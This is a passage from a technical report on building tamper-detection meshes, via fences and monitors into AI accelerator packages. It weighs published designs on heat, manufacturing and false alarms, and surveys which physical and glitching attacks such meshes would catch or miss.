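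The liquid in a microchannel lid carries the heat away sideways, so a mesh could go above the channels, where even thick plastic would not block heat. But the mesh would need openings for the liquid to enter and leave, probably several millimetres wide. An attacker who got in through one of them would only have to get through the lid's solid metal floor, which cannot sense damage. The cooler would also become a permanent part of the package, so a clogged channel could mean replacing the whole accelerator.

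### Printed caps

A cap is a shallow box that covers electronics from above and on all four sides. Candaele's *Electronic Packaging and Interconnect Tool Box for Secured Smart Systems* describes a cap from the French electronics company Thales with a mesh printed on its inner surfaces. A stream of gas carries fine droplets of silver ink through the printer's nozzle, so it can print on curved and sloping surfaces. Heating then fuses the silver particles into a conductor. The cap has two layers of lines with a thin polymer film between them. A laser cuts openings of about 50 by 200 µm in the film so that the layers can be connected.

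The test caps had lines 150 µm wide with gaps of 250 µm, and each mesh was several metres long. A single layer of such a mesh detects every hole at least 550 µm wide. A second layer placed midway between the lines of the first would lower that threshold to 350 µm, still 3.5 times the 100 µm target for a package.

Resistance varied by up to 5 per cent from cap to cap. The printed silver stayed stable for 1,000 hours at 125 °C, which is encouraging for use in a hot package. Candaele reports manufacturing and durability tests of the cap, but reports no tests of drilling or other attacks on it.

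On flat surfaces, the same printer can make lines less than 20 µm wide. A single layer of 20 µm lines with equal gaps would catch every 60 µm hole. The inside of a lid is mostly flat, so it would avoid the corners and slopes that gave Candaele's team trouble. But covering an 80 mm square at this spacing takes 160 m of line, compared with several metres in the test caps. Candaele says that faster production would need printers with several heads.

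The cap covers a circuit board and was not designed to carry a kilowatt of heat. If an accelerator's 2,300 W had to pass through 1 mm of ordinary plastic across the whole top of the package, the temperature difference would be about 1,200 °C, according to the formula. A cap could still serve as a frame around the dies, with a window for the cold plate, but its mesh would then have to connect to another mesh on the silicon.

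Candaele notes that data servers use a lot of power and have a large area to protect, but suggests that low or medium protection may be enough because they are usually kept in controlled facilities. That reasoning does not apply if the facility's owner is the potential attacker.

### A serpentine on the back of the die

Two research groups have put a monitored line on the back of a chip. *Backside Shield against Physical Attacks for Secure ICs* (Borel, Deschaseaux and colleagues, 2017) describes the design from CEA-Leti, a French microelectronics research institute. A winding metal line runs across the back of the die between two layers of polymer, one of which blocks infrared light. Vias through the silicon connect the line to the front of the die, where a circuit can check its resistance. A second metal layer, shaped to follow cavities in the silicon, blocks lasers.

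The most unusual feature is the deep cavities scattered at random across the back of the die, which make the silicon likely to break if someone tries to grind it away. Leti thinned its wafers to less than 200 µm, then attacked the prototypes with chemicals, ion beams and infrared lasers. It reports that the shield appears to be effective, partly because such attacks are difficult and require very sophisticated equipment. The test pieces had metal pads on one side and the shield on the other, so the experiments provide little evidence of how a hot, working processor would behave.

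The polymer layers would be the main problem in an accelerator. Even at only 5 µm thick each, together they would add about 67 °C on Rubin. Oxide could replace the polymer around the serpentine, but the cavities are also full of polymer and would leave less silicon to conduct the heat. A die designed to break easily under attack might also break in normal use, because an accelerator's large compute die has a cold plate pressed against it and bends slightly every time it heats up.

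### Copper lines inside the silicon

Miki, Nagata and colleagues at Kobe University avoided the polymer by burying the line in the silicon. In *Si-Backside Protection Circuits Against Physical Security Attacks on Flip-Chip Devices* (2020), they ground a finished wafer down to 40 µm, etched trenches about 10 µm deep into its back, lined the trenches with oxide and filled them with copper. The copper forms a continuous line, 15 µm wide with 10 µm gaps, that winds across the whole back of the chip without making it thicker. It detects every hole of 40 µm or more, well within the 100 µm target.

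The detector consists of three transistors and a latch, a circuit that stores one bit. It sends less than 150 nA through the line to ground. If someone cuts the line, the current stops, the voltage at the detector rises and the latch records an alarm. The detector takes up 0.0025 per cent of the chip's area and can sit beneath the copper, which protects it from lasers. A second buried conductor, held at a high voltage, can run beside the line. Anyone who tries to bypass part of the line by bridging it is likely to touch this conductor too, which also raises the alarm.

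When Miki and colleagues cut the line with a green laser, the alarm came immediately. An infrared laser disturbed the circuits when they aimed it at a gap in the copper, but not when they aimed it at the copper itself. They also touched a probe to the back of the chip to pick up electrical noise that reveals a cryptographic key. With the copper in place, the revealing part of the signal was more than 400 times weaker. These are good results for the attacks they tried, but the detector detects only breaks and short circuits, not small changes in resistance.

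The chip is also tiny. The table compares it with one of Rubin's compute dies, assuming that both have the same copper pattern and that each Rubin compute die dissipates half of Rubin's power. The prototype's heat flux is calculated from the 21.6 mA that its cryptographic circuit draws, assuming a 1.5 V supply.

| | Kobe prototype | One Rubin compute die |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 12 mm² | about 858 mm² |
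| Length of buried line | about 0.5 m | about 34 m |
| Resistance of line | about 55 Ω | about 3.9 kΩ |
| Heat flux | less than 0.01 W/mm² | about 1.34 W/mm² |

The longer line should still be easy to monitor, because the voltage would drop by less than a thousandth of a volt along 34 m of copper at the detector's current. Electrical noise from the processor would be a much bigger problem than in the prototype. A manufacturing defect could also occur anywhere along a line about 70 times as long as the prototype's, on a far more valuable die.

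Heat is less of a problem than in Leti's design, because much of it can flow through the silicon between the lines. But Nagata, Miki and Miura (2022) point out in *Physical Attack Protection Techniques for IC Chip Level Hardware Security* that the copper faces outwards once the chip is packaged. Solder or liquid metal on top would short-circuit the lines. An extra 1 µm of oxide would prevent this and raise the temperature by about 1 °C. Thinning the die to 40 µm gives the heat less silicon to cross, but also less silicon in which to spread away from hot spots.

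Kobe's later version looks more suitable for an accelerator. Nagata and Miki (2024), in *Si Substrate Backside*, put the copper lines in a separate piece of silicon 375 µm thick and bonded it to the back of a chip thinned to 20 µm, oxide to oxide, without glue. The lines are inside a stack about 400 µm thick, with plain silicon on the outside, so any ordinary thermal material could go on top.

A 1 µm oxide layer at the bond would add about 1 °C on average and about 3 °C at a hot spot with three times the average heat flux. The extra silicon would matter little because the whole stack is thinner than an ordinary die.

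The newer detector is more sensitive. It uses the sides of the copper lines as a capacitor and counts how long the capacitor takes to discharge. An approaching tool changes the count, and cutting a line drops it to its lowest value. Nagata and Miki show photographs of the sandwich but only a simulation of the detector. In an accelerator, the metal cold plate might also affect the count, so the monitor would have to distinguish a technician removing the plate from an attacker approaching with a tool.

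Changes in chip manufacturing could make this design easier to adopt. Nagata and Miki note that the most advanced processes are moving power wiring to the back of the silicon. To do this, the manufacturer bonds a carrier wafer to the other side of the chip, and in the finished package this carrier faces the cooler. The carrier could hold the mesh, so the design wouldn't need an additional piece of silicon.

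### The gaps between the dies

Putting a mesh inside each die would leave the gaps between dies uncovered. In a B200, the two compute dies and eight HBM stacks cover about 2,600 mm² of the 2,800 mm² interposer. The remaining 200 mm² or so includes the narrow gaps between the compute dies and the memory, directly above the wires that carry unencrypted traffic between them. The memory stacks would also need their own meshes, and memory manufacturers would have to agree on how to connect and monitor them.

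A single mesh over the whole group would close these gaps. *A Novel Structure for Backside Protection Against Physical Attacks on Secure Chips*, Leti's 2018 paper, proposes using its shield this way to protect a package of several chips that lack their own protection. Candaele's team made small packages of several dies in moulding compound and tried different wiring layers, including one with a mesh and another with 10 µm lines and gaps. An accelerator's dies could similarly be set in moulding compound, with the top ground flat to give the mesh a smooth surface.

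The insulation in such wiring layers is usually polymer, however, and 5 µm of it over Rubin's compute dies would make them 34 °C hotter. A memory stack, assumed to give off 40 W, would get about 9 °C hotter under the same layer, and memory loses data faster when hot. The manufacturer would therefore have to use oxide and deposit it at a temperature low enough not to damage the memory or the moulding compound. None of these groups has demonstrated this on a package as large as an accelerator's.

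### Connecting the top mesh to the monitor

The monitor circuit sits on or near a compute die, so a mesh in the lid needs an electrical connection down to it. The mesh lines could end at the rim of the lid, where solder, conductive glue or small springs would connect them to pads on the substrate. Wiring in the substrate and interposer would link those pads to the monitor.

These joints are a weak point because they bring both ends of each line together. Bridging two neighbouring lines in the middle of the mesh usually bypasses only a small part of the circuit, but bridging the two ends of a zone bypasses the whole zone. If the monitor checked only that current still flowed, an attacker could then remove the lid without triggering an alarm. The joints are also close to the seam at the lid's edge, one of the easiest places to reach from outside.

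A designer could put the joints further in, behind the mesh that protects the sides, and scatter the ends of the zones among dummy contacts at other voltages. The monitor should also measure each zone's resistance or capacitance, so that an attacker could not replace a zone with a plain piece of wire.

Heating would also strain the joints. An aluminium lid expands about 8 parts per million more per °C than an organic substrate. If the package warmed by 50 °C, a joint 40 mm from the centre would absorb about 16 µm of movement. A joint that cracked after thousands of such cycles would set off a false alarm.

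A mesh on the back of a die can have a shorter connection. *Packaging techniques for backside mesh connectivity* (Best and Li, 2022), a patent for the security company Cryptography Research, describes fine bond wires that run from the back of the die down to the substrate. Short traces in the substrate connect these wires to solder bumps under the die, which connect to a monitor on its front. The monitor measures the resistance of several lines and either compares it with stored values or derives a key from small differences between the lines. The European Patent Office granted the European version, EP 3682471, in November 2023.

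Cryptography Research chose bond wires because vias through silicon are expensive and less widely available. According to the patent, making such vias can also involve thinning the silicon, which gives an attacker less material to cut through. Best later presented a related technique for the defence industry, according to Rambus' *A focus on mission critical defense solutions at GOMACTech*. The technique adds metal to the back of a chip to block lasers, using packaging methods that work with chips from any factory.

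Bond wires would be awkward in an accelerator. They typically rise about 100 µm above the die, so the lid or cold plate would need a recess along the edge to clear them. Other dies and memory stacks sit close beside the compute dies, leaving few free edges for the wires. The wires also run outside the silicon, so they need protection from the side. *Embedded Package Security Tamper Mesh* suggests protecting them with a cage of other wires around and above them, but that would take up more space.

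Vias through the silicon avoid these problems because the connection stays inside the die. In Kobe's first prototype, the vias are 10 µm across and 43 µm tall and sit beneath the chip's ordinary contact pads. A mesh with 16 zones would need only 32 of them. HBM stacks already use such vias, so cost is a weaker objection for an accelerator than for a cheap security chip.

The objection to thin silicon still applies. In Kobe's bonded version, only about 20 µm separates the mesh from the transistors, and a drill advancing at 1 mm per second would cross that distance in 20 ms. A simple check for broken lines would be fast enough, but the 38 ms capacitance measurement used in Immler and colleagues' cover would be too slow.

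## Can the sides be closed at the stiffener ring, the underfill and the HBM stacks?

A package maker could probably close the sides, but only by adding new parts. The stiffener ring is solid metal and cannot detect a hole made in it. Underfill goes in as a liquid, so a manufacturer can't pattern lines in it. A wall of upright conductors around the dies looks more promising. IBM has described a fence of vias for stacked chips, and Broadcom has patented a cage of fine bond wires, but neither design has published test results.

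### The gap around the edge

If one mesh lies near the bottom of the substrate and another covers the backs of the dies, they leave a band about 2 mm high open around the whole package. The band consists of a little over 1 mm of substrate, the interposer with the solder joints above and below it, and about 0.7 mm of silicon.

If the interposer measures 50 × 60 mm and the package is 80 mm square, the interposer's edge is 10 to 15 mm in from the edge of the package. A 1 mm circuit-board drill could therefore reach the interposer from any side without touching the top or bottom mesh, even though those meshes should detect holes 0.1 mm wide.

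Upright conductors joined into a monitored loop could close this band. If each conductor has width w and their centres are a distance P apart, the smallest hole that must sever at least one of them is

w + P/n

where n is the number of rows. The formula assumes evenly staggered rows, so that the conductors in one row stand behind the gaps in another. With gaps as wide as the conductors, it gives 3w for one row and 2w for two, the same as for a flat mesh. Extra rows help less and less, because the result can never fall below w.

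The wall needs far less copper than the top or bottom mesh, but it crosses every joint between the parts of the package, and a joint can both give an attacker a way in and cause false alarms.

### The stiffener ring and its seam

The simplest way to add insulated lines to the ring is to glue a flexible circuit around its inner face. If the ring is 5 mm wide and 1 mm tall, that face is 280 mm long. A strip with 25 µm lines and gaps would need 20 lines, or 5.6 m of copper, to detect every 75 µm hole through the ring.

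Larger enclosures already use upright walls of this kind. The Broadcom patent *Embedded Package Security Tamper Mesh* describes a conventional box made of circuit boards with a mesh running through them, in which the side boards stand at right angles to the top one. It describes this construction as difficult and expensive to manufacture.

The seam below the ring is harder to protect than the ring itself. If the lines stop at the ring's lower edge, the adhesive beneath it leaves a slot perhaps 0.1 mm high around the whole package, and a thin, flat tool could pass through it.

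The flexible strip could instead continue past the ring and onto the substrate, where solder joints would connect its lines to pads. These joints would have to be close enough together to form part of the wall. Two staggered rows of joints 50 µm wide, with centres 100 µm apart, would catch every 100 µm hole, but would require about 5,600 joints. Heat would strain the joints only slightly, because a copper ring expands about 2 parts per million more per °C than the substrate. Warming by 50 °C would move a joint 40 mm from the centre by about 4 µm, a quarter as much as an aluminium lid would.

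The adhesive could also act as the insulator in a row of about 300 capacitors. The ring would be their shared plate, and each would have its own 1 mm long electrode on the substrate. With a typical epoxy, each capacitance would be about 1.8 pF. A tunnel 100 µm wide through the adhesive would lower one capacitance by about 0.13 pF, or 7.5 per cent. That drop is nearly 80 times the noise in the differential readings that Immler and colleagues took from their flexible cover. Prying off the ring would change all 300 capacitances at once.

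Epoxy's electrical properties drift with temperature and moisture, so the monitor would have to compare readings from neighbouring electrodes. The electrodes would detect only damage to the adhesive, so the ring would still need lines on its inner face.

Below the seam, the edge of the substrate is open down to the bottom mesh. In the substrate's thin outer layers, lines could run around the edge like the frames in IBM's circuit board. Copper layers there are about 45 µm apart, so with a 15 µm thick line in each, any 60 µm hole from the side would hit a line.

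The core is harder to close because it is perhaps 0.7 mm thick and has no copper layers inside. Only plated holes can carry a conductor through it, and these are typically at least 100 µm wide, so adding more rows would not quite meet the 100 µm target. Moving the bottom mesh above the core would avoid this problem, but the mesh lines would have less room between the connections.

### What underfill can and cannot do

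The normal assembly process cannot produce a mesh of lines inside the epoxy underfill. The assembler solders the interposer to the substrate, then applies liquid epoxy along the interposer's edge. Capillary action draws it into the gap and around the solder bumps. By then there is no exposed surface to print on. Candaele lists underfill in a roadmap of protective technologies as an alternative to a protective film, not as a sensor.

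Electrodes on either side of the underfill can still measure it. *Method and structure for flip-chip package reliability monitoring using capacitive sensors groups* (Davis, Fry and Sinha, 2020), an IBM patent, describes small metal plates on the die and matching plates on the substrate or interposer. Each pair forms a capacitor with the underfill as its insulator. A crack lets in air, which lowers the capacitance, and the order in which the pairs change shows how the crack is spreading. In the patent, the plates form grids at the corners of the die, where mechanical stress is highest, and also a ring around its edge.

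The plates are meant to predict failures, but a ring of them could also detect a hole. Suppose each plate is 1 mm long and 0.2 mm wide, with a 70 µm gap filled with typical underfill. Its capacitance would be about 88 fF, and a tunnel 100 µm wide would lower it by about 6 fF, more than three times the noise in Immler and colleagues' readings. About 220 plates would go all the way around the interposer.

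However, a crack only 1 µm thick across the whole plate would lower the capacitance by about 3 fF, half as much as the tunnel would. Davis and colleagues describe mechanical failures of the connections as common in these packages. Their detector can be sensitive because the chip keeps working after the first crack and the signal only prompts a repair. A tamper response that disables the accelerator would need much stronger evidence.

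A more distinctive filling would make tampering easier to recognise. For *Read-Proof Hardware from Protective Coatings* (2006), Tuyls, Schrijen and colleagues sprayed chips with a hard, opaque coating full of titanium dioxide and titanium nitride particles. Thirty sensors in the top metal layer of each chip measured the capacitance of the coating above them. The particles are randomly placed, so each chip gives different readings, which the team used to derive a 90-bit fingerprint.

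Fewer than four bits changed when an undamaged chip was measured again. Two holes made with an ion beam in the 6 µm coating of one chip, each 100 µm square and 1.5 µm deep, changed 14 bits. In another test, a hole 15 µm square and 4 µm deep changed the reading of the sensor beneath it by 34 units, compared with normal variation of about one unit.

These results show that sensors can detect very small holes in a filled material, but the coating lay directly on top of the sensors. Underfill is about ten times thicker than that coating. Its usual filler is silica, whose electrical properties are close to those of epoxy, so the random electrical variation would be much weaker. A manufacturer could add other particles, but they might stop the liquid underfill from flowing properly. Xi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Assurance for Heterogeneous Integration*, warn that changing the recipe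 of a compound that must fill such a narrow gap can leave it uneven and make the package less reliable.

Other proposals put separate sensors into the sealing material. Garb and colleagues mention a design that detects tampering through changes in radio signals between antennas embedded in the material. Kottur, Arjunamahanthi and colleagues (2025), in *Nanoelectromechanical Systems (NEMS) for Hardware Security in Advanced Packaging*, propose moving parts less than 100 nm across that react to pressure or vibration. They acknowledge that applying underfill, moulding and soldering could damage these parts, and that vibration and electrical noise could cause errors. They report no tests of a tamper sensor in a package.

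The most practical way to use the underfill gap is to connect spare solder bumps in a loop. Current would flow up one bump, along a short line on the interposer, down the next bump and along a line on the substrate. With bumps 80 µm wide and spaced 130 µm between centres, one row around the interposer would take about 1,700 bumps, roughly 1 per cent of the positions under it. One such row would detect any hole 210 µm wide, and three staggered rows would detect any hole 123 µm wide.

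This loop would run where the solder joints are under the most stress, so ordinary wear could break it. But Davis and colleagues note that the resistance of a chain of bumps rises to the failure limit only after extensive damage, so many small cracks that would disturb a capacitive sensor would not trigger the loop.

### IBM's via fence

Busby and colleagues deal with the seams in a stack of chips by making the solder joints part of the wall. The top and bottom layers of the stack carry flat meshes made with ordinary chip-wiring processes. Between them are one or more layers (three in the main drawing) with the circuits to be protected. The manufacturer thins each of these middle layers from 500–800 µm to 50–100 µm.

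Each middle layer has copper vias 10 to 25 µm in diameter around its edge. In one version, they are about 25 µm wide and 50 to 60 µm deep, with gaps of about 25 µm between them. The vias in neighbouring layers line up, and a micro-bump, a solder joint about 30 µm high and almost as wide, connects each via to the one above. The stacked vias and micro-bumps form columns that run from the lower mesh layer to the upper one.

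Copper lines about 10 µm wide connect the columns. A line on the upper layer joins the first column to the second, a line on the lower layer joins the second to the third, and so on. The current goes up one column and down the next, all the way around the stack. The fence passes through the ordinary underfill around the micro-bumps but does not use it as a sensor.

One row of 25 µm vias at a 50 µm pitch catches any 75 µm hole. The drawing shows three rows, which would catch any 42 µm hole if the manufacturer staggered them evenly. The joints between layers are as well protected as the silicon, because the micro-bumps have the same spacing as the vias.

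The monitor circuit sits inside the stack and can measure the rows together or separately. Busby and colleagues suggest that connecting the vias in a more random order would increase security. Neighbouring vias could also belong to two circuits of opposite polarity, as in *Embedded Package Security Tamper Mesh*, to expose any bridge between them.

Other designs make the monitor's signals harder to predict. *Continuity Check Monitoring for Microchip Exploitation Detection* (2010), another IBM patent application, describes a chip in which vias through the silicon connect to a metal plate on the back. Each time the chip starts, it can randomly select which paths to check. Some vias are decoys that look connected but are not, and the chip also raises an alarm if one of them starts to conduct. *Cryptographically secure shields* describes a chip whose shield has independent lines and uses a small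 cipher for protection. It also explains how vias through the silicon could help protect both the front and the back.

The patent application by Busby and colleagues gives dimensions and manufacturing methods, but no measurements or attack results for a finished fence. Knechtel, Patnaik and Sinanoglu (2019), in *3D Integration*, reviewed security methods for stacked chips three years after IBM's filing and still described "all around" shielding as something they envisioned.

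A newer design protects only the top. *Tamper sensor for 3-dimensional die stacking* (Lebuff, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a patent application from Xilinx, which AMD now owns, describes a network of small memory circuits spread across almost the entire top surface of a stack. The die below sends test signals through the network and reads the results through vias, which do not form a wall around the sides.

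### A fence around the interposer

All the layers in IBM's stack have the same outline, whereas an accelerator's dies sit side by side on a wider interposer. A fence that encloses them all has to follow the interposer's edge. A 50 × 60 mm interposer has a perimeter of 220 mm, so one row of vias at a 50 µm pitch needs about 4,400 vias. Three rows need about 13,200 and take up about 1 per cent of the interposer's area.

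The interposer is only one level of the wall, though. The table compares conductors for the levels between the bottom and top meshes. The sizes for the plated holes and mould vias are typical or assumed values.

| Level | Conductors | Width and pitch | Hole caught by one row | Hole caught by three staggered rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substrate core | Plated holes | 100 µm, 250 µm | 350 µm | 183 µm |
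| Gap under the interposer | Spare solder bumps | 80 µm, 130 µm | 210 µm | 123 µm |
| Interposer | Vias as in IBM's design | 25 µm, 50 µm | 75 µm | 42 µm |
| Beside the dies | Vias through moulding compound | 140 µm, 280 µm | 420 µm | 233 µm |
| Beside the dies | Bond wires as in Broadcom's design | 23 µm, 60 µm | 83 µm | 43 µm |

IBM's vias would meet the 100 µm target with a single row, but the plated holes and solder bumps would miss it even with three rows. Putting the bottom mesh on the underside of the interposer would leave the holes and bumps outside the secure volume. The wall would then start at the interposer, where manufacturers can make the finest conductors.

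False alarms would be a bigger problem than space. If each of the 13,200 vias has a solder joint at both ends, the fence has 26,400 joints in series. Even if only one joint in a million broke during the accelerator's life, about 2.6 per cent of packages would raise a false alarm, or about 2,600 in a cluster of 100,000 accelerators.

Monitoring the rows separately would greatly reduce false alarms. A hole right through the fence crosses all three rows, and any hole of 75 µm or more severs at least one via in each. The monitor could therefore raise the alarm only when two rows break at the same place. If it divided each row into 1 mm sections and joints failed independently, about one package in a million would raise a false alarm. Real cracks often spread from one joint to its neighbours, so the true rate would be higher.

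### Where the fence goes around the HBM stacks

HBM stacks seem well suited to IBM's fence because their dies, like the layers in IBM's design, are thin and already connected by vias and micro-bumps. A memory maker could add more vias around the edge of each die. Three rows would take up about 6 per cent of a 10 × 11 mm die, and a single row about 2 per cent. Across the eight stacks of a B200, even one row would require more than 50,000 vias.

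The memory makers deliver the stacks finished, so the accelerator's designer cannot add these vias later. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all HBM, and each would have to change every die in the stack, including the memory dies it also sells to other customers. They would also have to give up some area on those dies and agree with the accelerator's designer on how to monitor the fence.

A fence inside each HBM stack would not protect the unencrypted traffic in the interposer, so the package would also need a fence around the whole group. That outer fence would protect the memory too, making the inner fences largely redundant.

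| Place for the fence | What it leaves exposed | Who has to change their work |
|---|---|---|
| Inside each HBM stack | Wires between the memory and compute dies | Memory makers, accelerator designer |
| In moulding compound around all the dies | Substrate, if the bottom mesh is in the interposer | Interposer maker, package assembler, accelerator designer |
| At the stiffener ring | Nothing inside the ring, if it joins the top and bottom meshes | Substrate maker, ring supplier, package assembler, accelerator designer |

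The best place for the side fence is in the moulding compound around the dies. The assembler can build it around finished HBM stacks, so the memory makers don't have to change the sides of their product. This also keeps the fence short and close to the dies, with no seam at the stiffener ring to protect. A fence at the ring would enclose more space, but it would have to cross the substrate core or rely on a bottom mesh above the core.

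Users would also have to trust the assembler. Xi and colleagues point out that packages with dies from several suppliers give both chip factories and assemblers opportunities to make malicious changes, and that users can hardly check every via and solder bump. X-rays can show the structure inside, but the beam can corrupt data in memory chips. A rival state would probably have to inspect samples or watch the assembly to confirm that the fence was complete.

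### Moulded packages

IBM's application allows for vias through moulding compound as well as through silicon or glass, but a fence of vias beside the HBM stacks would have to be about 0.7 mm tall. The vias in IBM's specific version are only about twice as deep as they are wide. Even if they could be made five times as tall as they are wide, vias of that height would be 140 µm wide, and a fence of them could not catch every 100 µm hole, however many rows it had.

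Candaele's team made its small moulded packages using fan-out packaging. The manufacturer sets bare dies in moulding compound to form an artificial wafer, then adds wiring layers that can extend past the edges of the dies. A mesh in these layers can cover several dies and the compound between them, but only on one face of the package, so the sides remain plain moulding compound.

When Candaele described the test packages, they were still undergoing functional and reliability tests, and more advanced anti-tamper structures were the next step. His roadmap, which runs to 2022, includes a secure package with ten dies side by side, vias through the moulding compound and a printed mesh. A B200 also has ten compute dies and HBM stacks in total, but the paper gives no results for such a package and no indication that its dies would be as large as an accelerator's.

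### Broadcom's cage of bond wires

Bond wires can be much narrower than vias through moulding compound and still span the same height. In Broadcom's patent, a small security chip lies face up, and bond wires carry its signals down to the substrate. Higher protective wires run on both sides of each sensitive wire and reach the substrate farther out, forming a cage.

A monitored circuit zigzags through the cage, going down one protective wire to the substrate, up the next to the chip, and across a short metal line that covers the sensitive connection beneath. The patent gives a pad width of 30 µm and a wire thickness of 23 µm. Two protective wires with one signal pad between them are 60 µm apart from centre to centre, which leaves a gap of 37 µm. A single row with that spacing would catch every 83 µm hole made from the side.

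An accelerator's dies lie face down and have no signal wires to protect, so another version in the patent fits better. In that version, wires run from the mesh die on top of the chip down to the substrate around all four sides. These wires connect the mesh to the monitor and also form the side walls.

In an accelerator, a wiring layer over the whole group of dies could take the place of the mesh die. Wires from its edge to the substrate would pass outside the dies, the interposer and both layers of underfill, so the joints between them would not need their own sensors. Each row of wires around the interposer would need about 3,700 wires, or slightly more if they met the substrate farther out. The bottom mesh would have to be in the substrate, with vias or frames connecting it to the wires.

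The patent's remaining option replaces the wires with solder balls. A small board with a mesh sits on top of the package, and a ring of closely spaced balls with alternating polarities supports the board and connects it to the chip. Balls tall enough to clear a 0.7 mm HBM stack would be about as wide as they are tall, so one row would miss some holes more than a millimetre wide. Broadcom notes that bond wires can be placed closer together and give better protection. The patent also describes spacers inside the moulding compound that allow smaller balls, but the spacers must then form part of the wall.

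Thousands of fine wires would be delicate to assemble. Liquid moulding compound can push them sideways as it flows, and if two wires touched, they would set off the alarm or make the package fail its first test. The assembler would also have to keep the wires clear of handling tools until the compound hardened. The patent reports no tests of the cage, even on a small security chip.

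## Which attacks would a package mesh catch, and which would it miss?

A package mesh should catch most attempts to drill or grind into an accelerator. Researchers have done much less testing of attacks that enter at a seam or bypass one of the mesh's lines, so it is harder to judge whether the mesh would catch those. It would miss attacks that need no hole, such as disturbing the chip through its power supply or exploiting a flaw in its firmware. A government could probably open some packages anyway, but whether it could free thousands of accelerators at a bearable cost depends mainly on how often a failed attempt destroys the chip.

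### Drilling and grinding

A mesh detects drilling only if the hole is wide enough to cut a line. Finer lines catch smaller holes, and package makers can already print lines fine enough that a mesh would catch 100 µm holes. Drilling is also the best-tested class of attack. Immler and colleagues detected every 300 µm hole they made in their covers, and Kobe University's prototype chip raised the alarm at once when a laser cut its buried line. Neither test used anything like an accelerator package.

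Grinding, etching and polishing remove material over a wide area, so they are likely to break many lines at once. However, an attacker could remove material slowly and stop just short of the mesh, leaving the lines exposed but intact. A grounded copper sheet outside the mesh helps, because removing it disturbs the measurement. Immler and colleagues report that removing part of their cover's shield can degrade the capacitance readings until the circuit no longer works. In a substrate, a ground layer between the mesh and the solder balls could serve the same purpose. There is less evidence for grinding than for drilling, because Immler and colleagues began all their attacks on the cover with a drill, and CEA-Leti tried etching and ion beams only on simple test pieces.

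Before grinding the package, an attacker would probably take it off its circuit board, which cuts off the power. *Tamper Resistance* calls it "straightforward" to attack a smartcard's shield while the chip is off. A package mesh therefore needs a battery-powered monitor, or a key that the chip derives from the mesh and cannot start without.

### Entry at a seam

A mesh detects entry at a seam only if opening the seam changes something the monitor measures. In HP's Atalla module, two covers press against the circuit board, and prying them apart releases the pressure and opens several electrical contacts. The flexible cover that Immler and colleagues built relies on damage instead: its material is meant to bend once, during assembly, and bending it back is likely to crack the copper. The solid shield hides the cracks, so they are difficult to find and repair.

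An accelerator's lid and stiffener ring are rigid, so they would need contacts or closely spaced joints that break when someone lifts them. Pressure contacts look risky because the package bends slightly every time it heats up, and a contact that opened for a moment would set off a false alarm.

Seams are the largest gap in the evidence. Immler and colleagues mention a secure seam between their cover and the board but leave it out of their study. They judge removing the cover impractical but report no test. IBM's via fence and Broadcom's cage of bond wires have no published attack results either. A mesh that detects drilling through its middle may still miss an attack at its edges, and a package has several edges where rigid parts meet.

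### Bypassing a line

In a bypass, the attacker connects a substitute for the missing part of the mesh. The mesh catches this only if the monitor can measure a difference between the substitute and the original. According to *Tamper Resistance*, a researcher showed in 2018 that someone with good laboratory technique can attack a live chip protected by wires in epoxy.

Dividing a mesh into zones limits how much area a single bypass opens, but how much it helps depends on their layout. If a mesh 70 mm square is tiled with 16 zones, bypassing one opens about 300 mm², more than a third of a large compute die. If lines from all 16 zones run side by side everywhere, an attacker has to bypass all 16 to open even a small area, because 16 neighbouring lines are only 0.32 mm across when the lines and gaps are 10 µm wide. The drawback is that damage then affects several zones at once, as heating does,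 so the two are harder to tell apart.

Changing the test signals defeats a different kind of substitute, one that imitates the signal the monitor expects. If the monitor drives a line high or low at random, a fixed voltage matches half the time and would pass ten tests in a row less than once in a thousand tries. A plain piece of wire would still pass, because it carries whatever signal the monitor sends, so the monitor also has to measure the line's electrical properties. Those measurements could also reveal a probe. Immler and colleagues note that even an advanced commercial probe adds more than 20 fF, which exceeds the standard deviation they observed in differential capacitance.

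Varying the mesh layout between devices stops an attacker from using what they learned from one device on the next. The GORE envelope had a different layout in each device, but the flexible covers did not. The team that built the covers has since designed a scheme that would combine different pieces of the mesh for each measurement. This would suit a package because substrate makers normally print the same pattern on every unit, while a monitor can easily change which lines it connects.

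The cover detected both repairs the team attempted, although one left only a few readings wrong. Nobody has published similar tests on fine copper lines in a package. Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor's review of attacks on circuit boards, *SoK*, found few studies that measure how much a realistic attack disturbs the circuit. Most researchers instead report which of their own chosen test cases they detected, and detecting all of them does not show how likely a design is to catch a skilled attacker.

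### Interfering with the monitor

The mesh is useless if the monitor stops working before it can respond. An attacker may try to disable the monitor's sensing, cut its power or keep the alarm from reaching the circuit that erases the keys. Putting the monitor inside the secure volume protects against most of these attacks, because the attacker must get through the mesh to reach it. The package also needs enough stored energy to finish the tamper response if external power is cut. Immler and colleagues list this requirement but don't address it in their design.

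If a single monitor watches the whole mesh, an attacker has to disable only that monitor. Petrie and Aarne suggest a network of sensors that can each trigger the response independently. In an accelerator, the two compute dies and a small companion die could each monitor some of the zones. But each trigger can also fire by mistake, so having three could make false alarms up to three times as likely.

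Even after an alarm, erasure may not be complete. Memory can retain traces of its contents after losing power, and for longer in the cold, so the better security modules also have temperature alarms. *Tamper Resistance* reports that this retention varies unpredictably, and that a product may pass an erasure test with one make of memory chip but fail with the same make bought a year later. An accelerator maker would have to repeat the test whenever the memory that holds the keys changed.

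There is little published evidence on how monitors resist deliberate interference. The drilling tests by Immler and colleagues covered the mesh but not attempts to disrupt the circuit behind it.

### Attacks that never cross the mesh

An accelerator takes its power, clock and reset signals from a circuit board that the owner controls. A brief disturbance on one of these inputs can make a processor skip a step, such as checking the signature on its firmware. Harrison and colleagues treat supply voltage, reset lines and electromagnetic fields as signals that an attacker can manipulate without damaging the chip. A mesh would miss these attacks because they leave it intact.

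The defences belong in the chip, which can repeat important checks at random intervals, filter its reset line and detect sudden changes in voltage. Microsoft used random delays, repeated checks and better filtering to end one series of such attacks on its Xbox 360 console. Voltage detectors would be harder to calibrate in an accelerator, whose current can jump by thousands of amperes within a microsecond in normal use. A voltage converter inside the package would help, since the owner would then control only the converter's input.

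An attacker may also be able to work out a key from enough recordings of a chip's power consumption and electromagnetic field, which vary with the data it processes. According to *Tamper Resistance*, IBM gave the 4758 a solid aluminium shield and filtered its power supply. The shield sits inside the mesh, so an attacker can't cut a slot in it to let signals out without first setting off the alarm.

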